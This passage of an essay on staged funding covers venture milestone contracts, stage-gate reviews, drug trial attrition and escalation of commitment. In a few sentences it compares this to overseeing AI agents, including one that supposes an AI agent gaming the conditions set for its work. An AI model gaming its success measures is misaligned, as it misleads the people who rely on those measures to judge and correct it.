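A company's gatekeepers can argue about a vague condition in a meeting, but investors and founders may end up in court over one, so they need conditions that an outsider could verify. Kaplan and Stromberg found such a condition in 72.8% of their 213 financing rounds. Excluding conditions that only penalised founders for leaving, the share is 52.6%, or 60.2% for companies' first venture rounds.

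Most of these conditions affected something other than the next payment. Board seats depended on later events in 19.2% of rounds and voting rights in 15.5%, while investors held back part of the money in 14.6%. Payment depended on an action in 8.9% of rounds, on financial results in 4.2% and on other kinds of results in 3.3%, and some rounds used more than one of these conditions. When the contract set a time limit, it was typically 12 to 18 months after the closing.

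Conditions on control give investors an alternative to paying or stopping. If the company misses a target, it survives, but the investors decide what happens next. In one contract, the investors would gain a majority of the board if the company failed to recruit a chief executive within nine months. In another, they would take voting control if operating profit fell below an agreed figure. A principal could similarly narrow an AI agent's permissions after a missed milestone while a person works out what went wrong.

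Investors who held a majority of board seats and votes were also more likely to make payments conditional, so control didn't seem to replace conditions on money. Perhaps they wanted a reason to refuse payment that didn't depend on winning an argument with the founder, although the contracts don't show their motives.

Kaplan and Stromberg also looked at when a founder's shareholding depended on explicit performance targets. Such targets were more common in companies without revenue, as one would expect if investors were unsure about those companies. They were less common in volatile and research-heavy industries, where contracts relied more on shares that founders earned by staying in the job. That leaves the board to judge the founder's performance, and it can dismiss a founder who is doing badly. One explanation is that targets in those industries are a poor guide to whether the company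 is doing well, and easier to game.

*The Dynamics of Venture Capital Contracts* (Bienz and Hirsch, 2005) compares tranches with separate rounds, using the contracts for 464 rounds in 290 German companies between 1991 and 2004. Investors staged their money in 70% of cases. Of the staged cases, 59% used only separate rounds, 17% used only milestones and 24% combined the two. Milestones therefore affected about 29% of all rounds, roughly twice the share in Kaplan and Stromberg's American sample, even though Bienz and Hirsch counted a round only if at least a fifth of the investment depended on milestones. Milestones became more popular after the technology boom. The share of staged deals that used separate rounds alone fell from 86% before 1998 to 47% after 2000.

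Product milestones, such as a finished prototype or a satisfactory test, were more common in young companies just starting development, while financial milestones were more common in older ones that already had customers. A company with no product can agree on what its prototype should do, but nobody knows yet what sales would count as good in year four, which limits how far ahead anyone can write conditions. Bienz and Hirsch found that contracts relying entirely on milestones were more common in developed companies than contracts that combined milestones with later rounds. For a new project, it probably makes sense to write precise conditions for the next stage or two and decide the rest later.

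Founders can also have good reasons to want milestones. A milestone contract fixes the terms of the next payment before the existing investor can dictate them, which matters most to a founder who would struggle to find another investor. Consistent with this, Bienz and Hirsch found that companies with other sources of finance relied less on milestones alone.

Recent figures are mostly about life sciences, where a clinical trial or a regulator's approval makes a natural milestone. Cooley's *Q3 2026 Venture Financing Report* (2026), which covers deals that the US law firm worked on, found that 31.7% of life sciences financings in that quarter came in tranches. Cooley's *Deal Count Increases and Invested Capital Down for Late-Stage Rounds* (2025) put the share at 33.3% in the second quarter of 2025, and its *Up and Flat Rounds Increased; Recapitalization, Pay to Play and Redemption Decreased*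 (2026) put it at 23.6% in the last quarter of 2025. Small samples exaggerate these swings, since the 23.6% was 13 deals out of 55 and the 31.7% was 13 out of 41.

There is less evidence for other industries. Orrick's *European Venture Capital Deal Term Review 2025–26* (2026), which draws on more than 400 European deals, notes increased use of tranches and milestones without giving the share of deals that use them. In the United States, the NVCA, the venture investors' trade association, added standard wording for tranches to its model contracts in 2025, which suggests enough demand for lawyers to want a template.

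Investors also use this technique with large companies. In spring 2025, the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, with $10 billion payable first and $30 billion towards the end of the year. If OpenAI had not completed a corporate restructuring by then, the total could have dropped to $20 billion. Lawyers could verify this condition, and it didn't depend on how well OpenAI's products sold. OpenAI finished the restructuring in October, and SoftBank completed the investment in December.

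### How founders and teams game the conditions

Once a payment depends on a result, people will work towards that result, including in ways the funder didn't intend. Economists study this as a multitask problem, in which people put less effort into the tasks their contract doesn't reward. Suppose a start-up receives its next $2 million when quarterly revenue reaches $500,000. In the last week of the quarter, it could offer customers a huge discount and the right to return everything in January, so that it meets the target when someone checks, even though the goods might later be returned.

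Cornelli and Yosha (2003), in *Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Securities*, model this behaviour and call it window dressing. The investor in their model sees an early signal of how the project is going and can then abandon it. The founder would rather continue, so the threat to stop, which is the whole point of staging, also gives her a reason to improve the signal at the expense of the project.

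Bienz and Hirsch point out that window dressing is more likely where information is soft, meaning hard for outsiders to verify. Staging is also most useful for companies with this kind of information. An investor in unfinished software, for example, has to rely much more on what the founder chooses to demonstrate than an investor in a chain of bakeries, who can count the loaves.

Cornelli and Yosha's remedy is a convertible security, a claim on a fixed repayment that the investor can exchange for shares. The investor keeps the claim to repayment if the company looks mediocre, but is more likely to convert and take a share of the gains if it looks excellent. A founder who makes her results look better than they are reduces the risk that the investor will stop funding the company, but makes it more likely that she will have to share the profits. With well-chosen terms, the prospect of sharing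 the profits is enough to deter her from inflating her results.

It is hard to say how much this matters in practice. Some form of convertible preferred stock appeared in 204 of Kaplan and Stromberg's 213 rounds, which fits the theory, but investors have other reasons to like it. In the German sample, only 8% of the financing was convertible, although staging was common. German investors either had other ways to discourage window dressing or put up with it.

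Convertible securities would not discourage an AI agent from gaming a condition, because it has no shares to lose. The principal has to make the condition itself harder to game. In the start-up example, the investor could count revenue only after the return period ends. The charity could count subscribers who are still reading after a month. Both conditions delay the decision and can still be gamed, but faking a month of reading is a lot harder than running a prize draw.

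Teams can game a gate review without being dishonest. Cooper and Zhao describe project teams that came to define winning as getting through the gate, and spent their time on elaborate slides and rehearsed presentations instead of talking to customers or solving technical problems. Tougher conditions could easily make this worse, since a team that expects a harder review will spend longer preparing for it.

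### When strict conditions harm good projects

Strict conditions can also damage honest projects. In *Stage-Gate Controls, Learning Failure, and Adverse Effect on Novel New Products*, Sethi and Iqbal (2008) hypothesized that rigorous gate criteria make projects less flexible, that inflexible projects learn less, and that the lack of learning hurts sales of novel products. Data on companies' development projects supported each link.

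For example, suppose the pump's approved specification calls for 40 litres a minute. During trials, gardeners say the flow is fine but the noise is unbearable. The team could make a quieter pump that moves 30 litres a minute, but that pump would fail the next gate, so the team finishes the loud one. This is less of a problem with a familiar product, because the firm already knew what customers wanted when it wrote the specification.

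The study is observational, so other differences between firms with strict and relaxed gates may explain part of the pattern. But if the effect is real, counting false stops would not reveal it, because the loud pump passes every gate and goes on sale. The firm never finds out how the quiet one would have done.

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) explains why strict early conditions might discourage people from trying new methods. In the model, someone chooses between a familiar method and an untested one. The untested method is more likely to fail at first, but trying it produces information useful later. Manso finds that the best contract for encouraging exploration tolerates early failure, or even rewards it, and pays for long-term success.

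An example with invented numbers shows the effect. A team has three months. The familiar method succeeds in 60% of months. A new method either works every month or never works, with a 40% chance that it works, and one month is enough to find out. If the team sticks with the familiar method, it can expect 1.8 successful months. If it tries the new method first and goes back to the familiar one after a failure, it can expect 1.92, so the experiment is worthwhile.

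If the funder adds a rule that a failure in the first month ends the project, the familiar method yields 1.32 successes on average and the new one yields 1.2. A sensible team will then choose the familiar method, so the funder loses the better plan before it has stopped any project.

The rule does this damage because it is based on past results. After a failed experiment in the first month, the team still has two months and a method that works 60% of the time, so it can expect 1.2 more successes. A team that used the familiar method and was unlucky has the same prospects. A condition about future value would let both teams continue if 1.2 successes justified the cost. Manso's argument is therefore more of a problem for conditions about early results than for the value condition that Cooper recommends.

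It doesn't remove the problem entirely, because gatekeepers have to estimate those prospects, and a visible failure may make them too pessimistic. A funder can help by stating in advance what it hopes to learn. With a condition such as "by the end of the month, the team can show whether the new method works," a clear negative result counts as much as a positive one, and the team would fail only if it couldn't answer the question.

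### Lighter gates and protected budgets

Cooper has two replies to the complaint that gates are too rigid. One is to give each type of project, such as bold innovations, small improvements and requests from single customers, its own budget, which senior managers set once a year. Cooper calls these budgets strategic buckets. Projects compete only within their own bucket, so a risky new pump doesn't have to beat a safe change to the packaging. Each bucket can also have its own criteria. A firm might rank innovations by the Productivity Index and cost-cutting projects by the savings per person-day.

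A protected budget helps bold projects as a group, but it doesn't help gatekeepers tell good ones from bad. If most of the projects in a bucket are hopeless, the firm will fund the least hopeless until the money runs out. So the firm still needs to set a minimum standard and allow part of the bucket to go unspent.

The other reply is to make the gates more lenient. Cooper and Zhao want gatekeepers to ask whether there is a good reason not to continue. If there isn't, the project gets a conditional go, and the gatekeepers discuss which experiments to run next. Cooper and Zhao argue that people judge uncertain projects too poorly to make precise decisions, and that AI tools have made prototypes and tests much cheaper. They say early American gates were mainly meant to keep bad projects from using up resources, whereas many Chinese firms worry more about stopping a good project too early and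 learn by putting products in front of customers. That comparison relies heavily on Zhao's observations and conversations as a former ExxonMobil executive, so it is better treated as informed opinion than as a measured difference.

This advice is hard to reconcile with another article, in which Cooper calls for "gates with teeth" and complains that managers don't know how to say no. Under the new advice, projects continue by default, and whoever wants to stop one has to make the case. Cooper and Zhao acknowledge the danger, citing critics who call fast, repeated development cycles a "perpetual-go machine". They propose to address it with the live dashboard, which firms would have to build first.

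The $10 million project from the previous section shows roughly how lenient a gate can be. Suppose the gate never stops a good project. The riskier version, with a 30% chance of being good, still loses money on average unless the gate stops about 40% of the bad projects. For the version with a 60% chance, such a gate does at least as well as full commitment, even if it stops no bad projects. A default of yes therefore suits projects that are probably good or whose next stage is cheap, but not expensive long shots.

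Venture lawyers can soften conditions without giving up the investor's right to stop. Mondaq's *Milestone Money: NVCA Standardizes Tranched Financings* explains that when a company misses a milestone, the investor might pay part of the tranche, extend the deadline or renegotiate. Some contracts allow a 60-day grace period, or let the investor pay at the original price if the company came close enough.

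These fallbacks reduce false stops caused by bad luck or a badly chosen date. They also give the founder something to bargain over, and an investor who has granted two extensions may find it awkward to refuse a third. A contract can limit this by allowing only one extension and specifying what happens when it expires. For example, the terms could let the investor keep the money if nobody has confirmed by day 60 that the company met the condition.

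## Checking whether company gates stop failing projects

Precise conditions and limited extensions help only if gatekeepers act on them. The share of projects they stop doesn't by itself show whether they catch the failing ones. Suppose two firms each review 100 projects and stop 10, all of them failing. If the first firm had 10 failing projects, it caught 100% of them. If the second had 70, it caught only 14%. A high share doesn't show good judgment either, since gatekeepers who decided by coin toss would stop about half of all projects.

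Calculating a catch rate requires knowing which projects were failing. The firm usually learns this about the projects it continued, because the products go on sale, but it almost never learns what would have happened to the projects it stopped.

The PDMA estimate that one in four projects entering development succeeds commercially has the same weakness. Cooper takes it as a sign that gate decisions are very often wrong, and explains that firms later cancel the other three or see them fail in the market. The gates' catch rate depends on how many fall into each group. If 100 projects enter development and 75 fail, the later gates had a catch rate of 80% if the firm cancelled 60 of those 75 before launch, but 20% if it cancelled 15, and the number of successes is the same in both cases.

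Continuing a project also makes more sense as it nears completion, because less money remains to be spent. The $10 million project from earlier pays $25 million if it works. With $9 million still to spend, it needs a 36% chance of success to be worth finishing, but with $2 million left it needs only 8%. If its chance is 20%, gatekeepers should therefore stop it when $9 million remains but let it finish when $2 million remains. Both good and bad gatekeepers would probably kill few projects near the end.

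### What managers report about their gates

Cooper and Edgett's survey of 211 businesses covers how firms run their gates, not how many projects gatekeepers ended. Many firms don't run their gates in a way that could stop a project. In about half the businesses, gate meetings produced no decision and worked more like information sessions or project updates. In about half, gatekeepers commonly missed meetings or the meetings didn't take place. Only 37.3% of businesses said that gatekeepers generally made high-quality contributions, which means arriving prepared, having read the material and asking useful questions.

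Of the businesses that performed best at product development, 85% had written go/kill criteria for each gate, compared with about a quarter of the worst performers. Even among the best performers, only just over half thought their gate decisions were objective and based on facts, compared with 14.8% of the worst.

It is hard to know how much of this difference the gates caused. Cooper and Edgett sorted the businesses by asking respondents to rate their own firm from 0 to 10 on profit from new products relative to research spending, success in meeting sales objectives, and success in meeting profit objectives. Someone who is proud of their firm may rate both its results and its meetings highly. The best performers made up 12.9% of the sample and the worst 17.4%, so the comparison is between at most 27 businesses and at most 37. The gap in written criteria is too wide to be luck, but profitable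 firms may also find it easier to write criteria and get senior people to prepare.

Edgett runs Stage-Gate International and shares Cooper's commercial interest in the method. That interest could bias even the unflattering figures, because a firm with bad gates is a potential client.

Still, respondents probably didn't make their own meetings sound much worse than they were. A meeting that makes no decision can't stop a project, so if half of all firms hold such meetings and the other half catch 80% of failing projects, the average catch rate is 40%. That is below the roughly 47% that the riskier version of the $10 million project needed to break even.

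The survey also suggests that gatekeepers often rely on unreliable forecasts. On average, about half of projects missed their targets for sales, profit and market share. Some respondents blamed teams that set ambitious sales targets to win funding, while others blamed guesswork or badly executed launches. A product that missed its targets didn't necessarily fail, but the gatekeepers had approved it on a forecast that turned out to be too high.

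Cooper's impression of the firms he has investigated is harsher than the survey results. He writes that in many of them, nobody ever intended to kill a project once it was under way, and the gates after the initial approval were updates for management.

### How projects escalated at Sony Ericsson

In *Stage-Gate Escalation*, Klingebiel and Esser (2020) reviewed how the former phone maker Sony Ericsson allocated resources to innovation projects. They describe how commitment to a project can grow despite the gates.

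In the early stages, uncertainty makes a business case hard to disprove. For example, a team might expect to sell two million units of a phone due in shops in eighteen months. A gatekeeper suspects the real figure is half a million, but there is no finished phone to show customers and nobody knows what rivals will charge. The gatekeeper has only a hunch to set against the team's spreadsheet, so the project continues.

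Better information becomes easier to get later in a project, but by then people are increasingly focused on finishing, which discourages them from updating the business case. The phone's team could ask retailers how many they would order, but it is busy fixing the battery. The gatekeepers therefore see a project that is on schedule but has a year-old sales forecast.

Surprisingly, revising a project's business case downward appeared to make cancellation less likely. Klingebiel and Esser attribute this to the extra attention that the project received within the organisation.

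Revising the business case could itself build support for the phone, which until then was one of many projects. Senior managers might discuss it, lend it engineers and ask for a recovery plan, and someone might promise to turn it around. Cancelling it three months later would then mean giving up on the rescue as well as the phone. But the direction of cause is uncertain. Managers may revise a business case mainly when they already hope to save the project, in which case their support would have led to the revision.

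Klingebiel and Esser replicated the three findings with data from a second company, so the findings are probably not specific to one phone maker. Two companies are too few to show how common the pattern is. If it is common, Cooper's system of red flags, which draws senior managers' attention to projects in trouble, might lead them to send a rescue team to a project they should kill.

### What drug trials reveal

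Drug companies have to test their forecasts in trials on patients. In the United States, a new drug normally goes through three phases of trials before the company applies for approval. Phase I is small and mainly tests safety. Phase II involves up to a few hundred patients and also tests whether the drug works. Phase III can involve thousands. After each phase, the company decides whether to pay for the next.

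The company normally chooses a trial's endpoint, the result by which it will judge the drug, before the trial begins. In a cancer trial, this might be the share of patients whose tumours shrink. The team can't easily switch afterwards to a measure that makes the drug look better. A team developing a phone has no such constraint and can always find a new reason to expect two million sales.

Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (2024) covers 10,954 development programmes, each testing one drug for one disease, between 2014 and 2023. A programme entering Phase I had a 6.7% chance of reaching the market, down from 7.9% in an analysis three years earlier. The rates for each phase below come from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*, a summary by Citeline's parent company. The last column applies them to 1,000 programmes.

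| | Share that succeed | Programmes left from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 47% | 470 |
| Phase II | 28% | 132 |
| Phase III | 55% | 72 |
| Regulatory review | 92% | 67 |

More recent figures are mixed. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, writes that success rates across the industry are holding steady. SelectScience's *Breast cancer tops most-studied diseases list for fourth year* reports a count by the data company Phesi, which found that 31% of Phase II trials ended early in 2024, against an average of 20% before the pandemic. The two findings needn't conflict, because the share of trials that end early is not the share of programmes that fail. A company can complete a trial and then abandon the drug because of the results.

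These rates allow a rough estimate of the catch rate after Phase II. Of the 470 programmes that enter Phase II, 338 stop there and 132 continue, but 65 of those 132 never reach the market. If all 338 stopped programmes would have failed anyway, the gate caught 338 of 403 failures, or 84%. Stopping 338 programmes at random would have caught about 72% of the failures, because 338 is 72% of 470. The true catch rate is probably between 72% and 84%, depending on how many of the abandoned drugs would have succeeded, which nobody knows.

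That is still a high catch rate. It shows that a process with stages and gates can end most of the projects that enter it, but not that the companies chose the right ones to end. Companies also stopped some drugs for reasons that had little to do with whether the drugs worked. Norstella notes that companies discontinue many drugs that are neither first nor best in their class, because these may not earn back their costs. Epistemic AI (2026), which sells software for analysing trials, reports that strategic business decisions were a leading reason for ending trials in Phases II and III. In Cooper's terms, these drugs failed on value, so stopping them may have been right.

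Researchers can study these reasons because the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov requires companies to give a reason when they stop a trial. As the European research laboratory EMBL points out, published drug research is biased towards successes, so a registry that includes failures is valuable. But the companies write the explanations themselves, and "business decision" can cover many different reasons.

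Trial results are also more open to interpretation than the success rates suggest. A guest column in Clinical Leader (2026), a trade publication, argues that teams should set thresholds for stopping a project as well as for advancing it, because they tend to interpret ambiguous Phase II results optimistically. One of its examples is a group of cancer drugs called KRAS G12C inhibitors, which shrank tumours in patients who had already had many treatments. Shrinking tumours doesn't necessarily help patients live longer, so a company could meet an endpoint it chose in advance and still know little about whether the drug was worth developing.

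### Small firms and weak drug candidates

If trial results alone determined whether a drug was continued, companies with similar results would make similar decisions. *Organizational Scope and Investment* (Guedj and Scharfstein, 2004) tested whether the type of company also mattered, using 235 cancer drug candidates that public companies brought into trials between 1990 and 2002. It compared mature firms, which had several drugs on the market or in development, with early-stage firms, which had no product on sale and often only one candidate.

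Their model is simple. Suppose a drug has a probability *p* of succeeding in Phase II. Success is worth *X*, the trial costs *I*, and the company could get *A* for the compound by stopping now. The company should continue if:

*pX* − *I* ≥ *A*

A manager who would lose a job or years of specialised knowledge if the project ended also gains a private benefit, *b*, from continuing. This manager will go ahead if:

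*pX* − *I* + *b* ≥ *A*

For example, if success is worth $100 million, the trial costs $25 million and the compound would sell for $5 million, the company should continue only if the chance of success is at least 30%. If continuing is worth an extra $10 million to the manager, the manager will continue at 20%. Drugs with a chance between 20% and 30% then go into trials, although shareholders would be better off if the company sold them.

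Managers at mature firms may be just as attached to their projects, but in the model more senior people make the decision, and they have other drugs to choose from. Guedj and Scharfstein therefore expected early-stage firms to start more Phase II trials and get worse results from them. They expected both effects to be stronger at early-stage firms with plenty of cash, because those with less would have to persuade outside investors to pay.

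The results fit these predictions. In the table, early-stage firms count as cash-rich if they had at least $30 million. Some of the counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Mature firms | Early-stage firms with less cash | Cash-rich early-stage firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates in Phase I | 139 | 55 | 41 |
| Moved to Phase II within two years | 63 (45%) | 28 (51%) | 31 (76%) |
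| Of those, moved to Phase III within three years | 22 (35%) | 7 (25%) | 1 (3%) |

The cash-rich firms put three-quarters of their candidates into Phase II, and only one of those 31 went on to Phase III. Of all the candidates that entered Phase II within two years, regulators eventually approved 28.6% of those from mature firms and 8.5% of those from early-stage firms.

The medical results support the same conclusion but are less certain. On average, tumours shrank in 12% of patients in the mature firms' Phase II trials and 6% in the early-stage firms' trials. When Guedj and Scharfstein included only trials that started within two years of Phase I, the simple difference was 4.4 percentage points and not statistically significant.

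Guedj and Scharfstein checked whether early-stage firms were sensibly taking bigger risks for bigger returns. The difference in moving to Phase II remained after they allowed for market size and the novelty of the drug. Drugs launched by early-stage firms earned an average of $12.7 million in their first year, compared with $99.7 million for those launched by mature firms. That comparison is weak because it includes only seven launches by early-stage firms, and large companies presumably have better sales forces.

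A shortage of money doesn't seem to be the main reason so few of the early-stage drugs reached Phase III, because the firms with less cash did better than the cash-rich ones. It could still have played a part, since Guedj and Scharfstein cite an average cost of $86.3 million for a Phase III trial, and even a firm with $30 million in the bank couldn't pay for one by itself.

The model doesn't distinguish selfish managers from sincere ones because, as Guedj and Scharfstein acknowledge, *b* could also represent excessive optimism about the drug. Either way, a firm with a single project is a poor judge of whether to end it. Having an outside partner didn't seem to help. The early-stage firms had alliances for 62.5% of their candidates, typically with a large drug company that paid towards development in return for rights to the drug. These candidates were about as likely to move forward as the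 rest.

### When a delay keeps a project alive

Guenzel and Liu (2024), in *Excess Commitment in R&D*, counted actual terminations on a much larger scale, using data on more than 10,000 clinical trial projects that US companies started between 1985 and 2019. Companies ended the project at about 31% of decisions, which again suggests that drug companies are quite willing to stop.

Guenzel and Liu examined whether that willingness depends on how much a company has already invested. Companies tell the registry when they expect each trial phase to finish, so Guenzel and Liu could measure each delay. The average phase finished almost a year late. Delays cost money, but a delay in a completed phase doesn't make the next phase any cheaper, so it gives the company no obvious reason to continue. Yet companies were less likely to stop after a longer delay. An increase of one standard deviation in the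 delay, a typical difference between projects, reduced the chance of termination by about 4 percentage points.

Delays were unrelated to independent measures of a project's quality and to its expected sales, which suggests that the delays didn't happen because good drugs take longer to test. Guenzel and Liu also looked at delays caused when hospitals and other trial sites became busier with other companies' trials. These delays should have nothing to do with the drug, but they had a similar effect.

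The effect was twice as strong when the same chief executive had been in charge throughout the phase. It was also stronger when the chief executive's wealth depended more on the share price, perhaps because investors treat a cancelled drug as bad news. This matches the findings of laboratory studies of escalation of commitment, although here the decisions were real and expensive.

Companies with delayed projects started fewer new ones, so part of the loss was drugs they never began developing. The drugs that reached the market because of a delay caused only slightly more harmful side effects, and the difference was not statistically significant. Delays also made companies more likely to bring out drugs for diseases that lacked treatments, so a project continued for a bad reason can still produce something useful.

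A typical delay lowers a company's chance of stopping by 4 percentage points, from 31% to about 27%, so it weakens the gate without disabling it.

There seems to be little comparable evidence on ordinary products such as phones or garden pumps. No public registry requires their makers to list the projects they start and explain why they stop any of them, so researchers have to rely on surveys or on companies that share their records.

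### Bad practice or bad design

Cooper thinks the method is sound but that firms use it badly. In his article calling for gates with teeth, he says failing projects continue partly because of company politics, pressure from executives and reluctance to waste what the firm has already spent. He recommends more discipline at the gates.

Critics think the method causes some of the trouble. In a review of the stage-gate model, Baxter and colleagues ask how it can cope with the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take and how much they will cost. A more general criticism is that early forecasts are too uncertain to refute, and later the project has momentum and people's careers depend on it, so any process of this kind will rarely stop a project late.

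Cooper is right that many firms don't follow the method. A gate meeting that ends without a decision isn't a fair test of it. Cooper also asks teams to bring current financial estimates to each gate, so the Sony Ericsson meeting where gatekeepers had an out-of-date business case isn't a fair test either. The drug industry also contradicts the strongest version of the criticism, because companies there stop most programmes after Phase II, even though each has taken years and people's careers depend on it.

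But discipline would not have solved everything. A well-prepared gatekeeper with a scorecard still can't disprove a sales forecast for a phone that doesn't exist yet. Mature and small firms made different decisions about the cancer drugs, even though the drugs went through the same sequence of trials and faced the same regulator. Delayed drugs were also more likely to continue, despite the industry having plenty of data and experts.

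The survey shows only that firms that rate themselves highly also tend to rate their gates highly. A better test would follow firms before and after they adopted Cooper's practices and count the projects they continued after the business case had collapsed. Until someone runs that test, it seems reasonable to believe that better-run gates stop more failing projects, but not that they stop most of them.

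The timing of the evidence probably explains part of the difference between drugs and phones. Guedj and Scharfstein cite averages of about $39 million spent on a drug's trials by the end of Phase II and another $86 million for Phase III, so a company learns whether the drug seems to work just before the largest expense. At Sony Ericsson, gatekeepers lacked the information to refute a business case in the early stages, and by the time they could get it, the organisation was concentrating on finishing the project.

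A firm can change this by paying for the decisive test earlier. The garden pump's maker could have put a rough prototype, about as noisy as the finished pump would be, in twenty gardens before designing the final version. A principal could do the same with an AI agent. The charity, for example, could first try its newsletter agent on 200 subscribers. It would have to decide beforehand how many should still be reading a month later, because otherwise it might come to see a number as low as 30 as encouraging.

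Tests like these won't suit every project, and stricter gates can also end good ones. *Get fat fast* asks whether Stage-Gate leads companies to drop projects that could have succeeded, and looks at projects whose workload people usually underestimate. Suppose a project should take 300 person-days, but its team first estimates 150 and raises the estimate at each gate. The gatekeepers see a project that keeps getting worse, although it was always going to take 300 person-days and may well be worth it. If they stop it, they may replace it with a newer project whose estimate is just as wrong but not yet corrected.

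## Checking whether venture investors stop failing companies

Venture investors have better reasons than most company gatekeepers to stop failing work. Their own income depends on returns, and they compete with other firms for good deals. They also get plenty of practice, since about a third of venture investments eventually fail, according to *Escalation of Commitment in Venture Capital Decision Making* by Devigne, Manigart and Wright. In each new round, they must decide again whether to invest, at a new price. An investment committee typically has to approve the payment, and co-investors can offer a second opinion. If staged funding still fails to stop bad projects under these conditions, inexperience or a lack of money at stake is unlikely to be the reason.

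### Fewer terminations as the rounds go on

*Throwing good money after bad?* (Guler, 2007) combined a qualitative study of how venture firms make these decisions with data on US investments between 1989 and 2004. This is the study McGrath described.

The statistical test compares how often investors stop funding companies with how often companies succeed. Guler counted an investor as having stopped from the first round it did not join, and used a stock-market listing or a sale of the company as a proxy for the investor's financial success. If investors learn something in each round, the two rates should move in opposite directions. Suppose an investor drops 20 of every 100 companies when 10 in 100 are succeeding. If only 5 in 100 are succeeding two rounds later, the investor should then drop more than 20 of every 100.

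Guler found the reverse. Firms became less likely to stop as they took part in more rounds, despite evidence that expected returns were declining.

Investors took part in an average of 1.93 rounds per company, so "more rounds" usually means a second or third decision. The measure of success is also rough, because a desperate company can sell itself for almost nothing and still count as a success. Devigne and colleagues examined this problem in European data and classified only 33% of sales and buy-outs as successful. American sales may have gone better, but some of the successes in Guler's data were probably failures.

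### Why investors keep paying

Investors may keep funding failing companies because they grow attached to them and hate admitting mistakes. Guler interviewed venture capitalists and managers of the companies they funded for an earlier dissertation, *A study of decision making, capabilities and performance* (2003), and concluded that these personal biases were only part of the explanation. The way venture firms organise their investments also gives them reasons to continue.

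Some of the pressure comes from other partners in the firm. The investment committee is meant to correct for each partner's attachment to a company, but its members can end up protecting each other's bad investments. Suppose one partner wants another $2 million for a struggling software company she backs. A colleague on the committee thinks the company is hopeless, but next month he will need her vote for a struggling company of his own. He approves the payment, and she will probably do the same for him.

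Co-investors also add pressure to keep funding a company. Some contracts contain "pay-to-play" clauses, which strip an investor that sits out a round of rights or an unusually large part of its stake. People in the industry also strongly expect investors to stand by a company when conditions get tough.

Guler also points to the role of limited partners (the pension funds, endowments and other institutions that supply most of a fund's money). A firm that gives up on a company has to show them a loss, perhaps while asking them to invest in its next fund. The dissertation also gives a fund's limited life as a possible cause of overinvestment. A fund with three years left has little time to start again with a new company, which may make an existing one look more attractive than it is.

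The safeguards against one person's bias can therefore create new reasons to continue. Adding reviewers helps only if they can refuse without losing much themselves. If the charity from earlier asked its heads of fundraising, events and publicity to review the newsletter agent, and all three used the newsletter's subscriber list, a refusal would be little more likely than with one reviewer.

### Failures are harder to read than successes

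Some venture firms handle failing companies better than others. Guler (2007), in *An Empirical Examination of Management of Real Options*, found that a firm's industry experience, its record of taking companies public and its distance from the company helped explain how it invested in unsuccessful companies, but not how it invested in successful ones.

Guler suggests that progress is relatively easy to recognise, whereas signs of failure are ambiguous. If a company doubles its paying customers, almost any investor will want to continue. If it misses its sales target because a large customer has postponed an order, one investor may see bad luck and continue, while another may see a product that nobody urgently needs and stop investing.

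According to the dissertation, firms with more investment experience and fewer spare resources seemed better at ending unsuccessful investments. Spare money makes it easier to avoid that decision. The finding about spare resources resembles the evidence on cancer drugs, where small companies with plenty of cash pushed weak candidates into further trials.

A venture firm's ability to stop failing investments may matter a lot for its returns. In *Pulling the Plug*, Guler (2018) found that firms better at this performed better, while differences in how firms managed successful investments did not explain performance. Good performance could also make stopping easier, because a firm with an excellent record gets offered the best new companies and so gives up less by dropping a weak one. But if nearly all investors know what to do with a success, it makes sense that the ability to stop failures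 would separate good investors from mediocre ones.

### Domestic and foreign investors

If personal and social ties keep bad investments going, investors with fewer ties should find it easier to stop. Devigne and colleagues tested this by comparing domestic venture investors with foreign ones, which invested either directly across the border or through a local branch. Their sample was 684 technology companies in seven European countries, all of which received their first venture money between 1994 and 2004, and the data run until 2011.

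Devigne and colleagues used Guler's method with several changes. They counted bankruptcies and fire sales as terminations, reasoning that these mostly happen when investors refuse further support. They also assumed that an investor had stopped funding a company if it had no new round or exit within 1,888 days (just over five years).

Across the whole sample, both successes and terminations became less frequent in later rounds, as Guler had found in the United States. The table shows how each rate changed with one more round of investment, after allowing for differences such as the company's age and sales. The percentages are calculated from the published coefficients.

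| Change with each further round | Domestic investors | Cross-border investors | Local branches of foreign firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of successful exits | 23% lower | 13% higher | 8% higher |
| Rate of terminations | 25% lower | 10% lower | 18% lower |

Devigne and colleagues conclude that domestic investors escalate their commitment to failing companies while cross-border investors terminate efficiently. Their evidence supports the claim about domestic investors better. Domestic investors' prospects of success got worse, yet they terminated less often. For cross-border investors, neither the change in success nor the change in termination was statistically distinguishable from zero. The change in success differed clearly between the two groups, but the change in termination rates did not differ significantly.

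Foreign investors may therefore have held companies that were improving, which gave them less reason to stop. The table doesn't show what they would have done with companies that were getting worse.

When an investor continued after a co-investor had stopped, 50.2% of the investments ended unsuccessfully if the remaining investor was domestic, compared with 36.1% for cross-border investors and 30.0% for branches. This is consistent with domestic investors persisting with worse companies. But foreign investors had a higher ratio of successes to terminations overall, so part of the gap may come from choosing better companies in the first place. About half of the domestic investors' continuations had not ended unsuccessfully by 2011, so the co-investor who left was not always right.

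Devigne and colleagues tried to account for differences in selection. They used national restrictions on foreign investment to model which companies attracted cross-border investors, and they repeated the analysis with only the investors who had joined in the first round. The results were similar, which makes it less likely that foreign investors simply preferred older and safer companies. Devigne and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have removed the problem completely.

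### The companies that remain

A different selection problem affects any study of later rounds. Investors have already dropped some of the worst companies by then, so the termination rate should fall if the gates work.

Comparing terminations with successes answers the simplest version of this objection. If only bad companies had left, the remaining ones should have succeeded more often, but their success rate fell. However, good companies also leave when they go public or find a buyer, which could lower the success rate of those that remain.

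In the invented example below, an investor starts with 400 companies. In each round, half of the strong companies exit successfully and the investor stops funding half of the failing ones. The middling companies continue.

| | First round | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong companies | 80 | 40 | 20 |
| Middling companies | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| Failing companies | 160 | 80 | 40 |
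| Successful exits | 40 (10%) | 20 (7%) | 10 (5%) |
| Companies the investor stops funding | 80 (20%) | 40 (14%) | 20 (9%) |

Both rates fall, as they did in Guler's data and in Europe, even though the investor's judgment never changes and its catch rate stays at 50%. The rates fall because the share of middling companies in the group rises from 40% in the first round to 73% in the third.

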